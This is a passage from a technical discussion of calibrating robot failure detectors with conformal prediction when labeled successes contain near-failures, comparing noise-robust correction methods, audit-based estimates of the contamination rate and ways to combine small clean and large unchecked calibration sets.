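The correction is harder to justify if the developer has to review a random sample to find near-failures, because the same review also finds clean successes. At ε = 0.2, finding ten near-failures takes about 50 reviews, which also yield about 40 clean successes, enough to calibrate directly at α = 0.05. With 40 clean successes, the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across calibration sets. In the example, the corrected threshold would need about 190 labeled successes to be as stable, even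 if the developer knew ε and F₁ exactly. The correction is more attractive when near-failure scores come from another source, such as staged slips or an earlier test campaign, provided that those near-failures score like the ones in the calibration set. It is also more attractive at α = 0.01, where direct calibration takes 99 clean successes.

### Why the correction works better for image classifiers

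Conformal prediction for a classifier produces a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The score measures how badly a label fits an image. Wrong labels in the calibration data usually fit badly, so they raise the threshold and make the sets too large. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) describes the same problem for numerical predictions, where ignoring the noise makes the intervals very wide.

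Clarkson and colleagues correct for this with Contamination Robust Conformal Prediction. It estimates the gap between the clean and observed score distributions, shifts the rank by that amount, and adds a safety margin for estimation error. They prove that with this margin the prediction sets contain the true label at the intended rate, if the noise rates are known and the errors depend only on the true label. In their experiments the method made the sets smaller, although Wang describes it as inflating the threshold to withstand any contamination.

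They tested it with 10,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 10% on CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs labeled by paid workers.

| Wrong labels | Error rate, standard | Error rate, corrected | Labels per set, standard | Labels per set, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 9.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 9% | 6.0% | 10.1% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 18% | 2.3% | 9.7% | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 40% | 1.0% | 8.3% | 5.5 | 2.2 |

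On simulated data with 20% noise, the standard method's error rate was between 1.1% and 4.9%, depending on the classifier and the dataset. The correction raised it to between 8.3% and 8.5%.

These results depend on a classifier's ability to score any label for any image. If wrong labels are random, Penso and colleagues can obtain F₁ by scoring every possible label for each calibration image and averaging, without having to identify which labels are wrong. A robot failure detector gives each episode only one score, and relabeling a clean success as a near-failure does not change that score, so F₁ has to come from real near-failures.

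A developer could get around this with an imperfect judge. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* and Clarkson and colleagues both relate the observed labels to the true ones through a table of probabilities, which they then invert. Suppose a vision-language model sorts the successes into a smooth-looking group with 10% near-failures and a rough-looking group with 60%. Two mixtures with different known proportions are enough to solve for the clean distribution:

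F₀(q) = 1.2 × F_smooth(q) − 0.2 × F_rough(q).

This requires the judge's verdict to be unrelated to the detector's score among clean successes and, separately, among near-failures. A clean but jerky episode may well look rough to the judge and also get a high score from the detector. If so, the episodes judged smooth include too few high-scoring clean successes, and the threshold comes out too low.

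Small groups also make the estimate of F₀ unstable. If only five episodes look rough, moving one of them across the threshold changes the estimate by four points, almost as much as α. Safety margins therefore have to grow as groups shrink. In *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, the main part of the margin depends on the smallest class and roughly doubles when that class shrinks from 40 cases to 10. For two equally common classes with 20% random noise, Clarkson and colleagues' margin is 6.3 points with 100 cases, and about 3,900 cases are needed to reduce it to one point.

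Penso and colleagues use a margin that does not grow with the number of classes. At ε = 0.2 and 95% confidence, the margin is 22 points for 100 cases. Adding it to a 95% target would require more than 100% of clean successes to score below the threshold. The margin falls to five points only at about 2,000 cases. In their experiments, they found the margin overcautious and reached the intended rate without it, but a developer who leaves it out loses the guarantee.

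Bashari and colleagues decided against an explicit noise model for outlier detection because such models are hard to estimate and outliers are far rarer than normal cases. Near-failures can be common enough in robot data to estimate such a model, but the small number of episodes still makes this difficult.

### Estimating ε from a random audit

Both corrections need ε, which the developer can estimate by reviewing every episode in a random sample of labeled successes and computing a binomial confidence interval from the number of near-failures. The last column below gives the smallest calibration set for the worst-case correction at α = 0.05 when ε is set to the upper end of that interval.

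| Near-failures found | 95% interval for ε | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 6–44% | 35 |
| 10 of 50 | 10–34% | 30 |
| 20 of 100 | 13–29% | 28 |
| 40 of 200 | 15–26% | 27 |

A poor estimate of the near-failure rate does little harm to the worst-case correction. If the developer assumes 34% and the true rate is 40%, the false-alarm rate on clean successes is at most 5.5%. For the correction that uses F₁, the lower end of the interval is safer when near-failures score high. After finding 10 near-failures in 50 episodes, the developer would assume 10%, which still raises detection from 64% to 77% in the bell-curve example.

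If an audit finds no near-failures among 20 reviewed successes, ε could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Reviewers' mistakes also distort the estimate, especially when near-failures are rare. If 5% of successes are near-failures, a reviewer who misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of clean successes will report a rate of about 9%.

A developer who has a small set of clean successes can also use the scores to look for contamination. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) computes a conformal p-value for each case in an unreviewed dataset and tests whether the contaminated share exceeds a chosen limit. One of its test statistics is the number of p-values above a cutoff. Suppose the developer compares 200 unreviewed successes with 39 clean ones. If all 200 were clean, about 100 would have p-values above 0.5. If only 84 do, the clean share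 is roughly 84%, which suggests an ε of 16%.

This estimate tends to be too low because some near-failures also have p-values above 0.5. It misses near-failures that score like clean successes, but these barely affect the threshold. The 39 reference episodes also add noise, so a shortfall of 16 could easily be due to chance.

### A small clean set and a large contaminated one

Many developers could carefully review 40 episodes and have hundreds more that nobody has checked. Bashari and colleagues leave open how to safely combine a small clean set with a large unchecked one. They suggest calibrating an outlier detector on the clean set, using it to remove suspicious cases from the large set, and accounting for the normal cases it removes by mistake. They expect the theory to be difficult.

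If the cleaning uses the failure detector's own score, the large set adds very little. The small clean set determines the cutoff, and the cleaning removes every clean success above it from the large set. The large set then contains no information about clean scores beyond the cutoff, where a stricter threshold would have to lie. The cleaning therefore needs a second signal, such as contact force.

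*Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) offers a partial answer by combining a small set of real calibration data with a large set that may be synthetic. A function called the score transporter maps the real scores onto the scale of the large set by matching their quantiles, and calibration then uses both sets. The method improved efficiency with as few as 15 real cases. The error rate is close to its target when the two score distributions are close. A further bound holds even if the small set was used to help build the large one.

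That last property would let a developer clean the large set using the reviewed episodes and then treat the result as the synthetic data. But any remaining near-failures would distort the highest scores, which determine the threshold. The numerical prediction experiments used older survey-style panels as the large set and a recent panel as the small one, which is a different kind of mismatch.

*Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) uses information that is available only during calibration. It assumes that this information explains which calibration cases are corrupted, so that corruption is unrelated to the data among cases with the same information. The method reweights the usable cases to represent the whole population, and it does not need the extra information to make predictions.

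Suppose reviewers can confirm 90% of clean successes at open tables but only 45% of those in crowded bins, where the gripper is often hidden. A threshold based on the confirmed episodes would give the bins too little weight. Counting each confirmed bin episode twice corrects this, provided that the clean successes reviewers couldn't confirm have detector scores similar to those of the confirmed ones in the same kind of scene.

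Reweighting fails when the extra information determines which successes are near-failures. If every success with a peak force above 200 newtons counts as a near-failure, there are no clean successes at 300 newtons to reweight. The developer can instead use the force readings to remove the near-failures.
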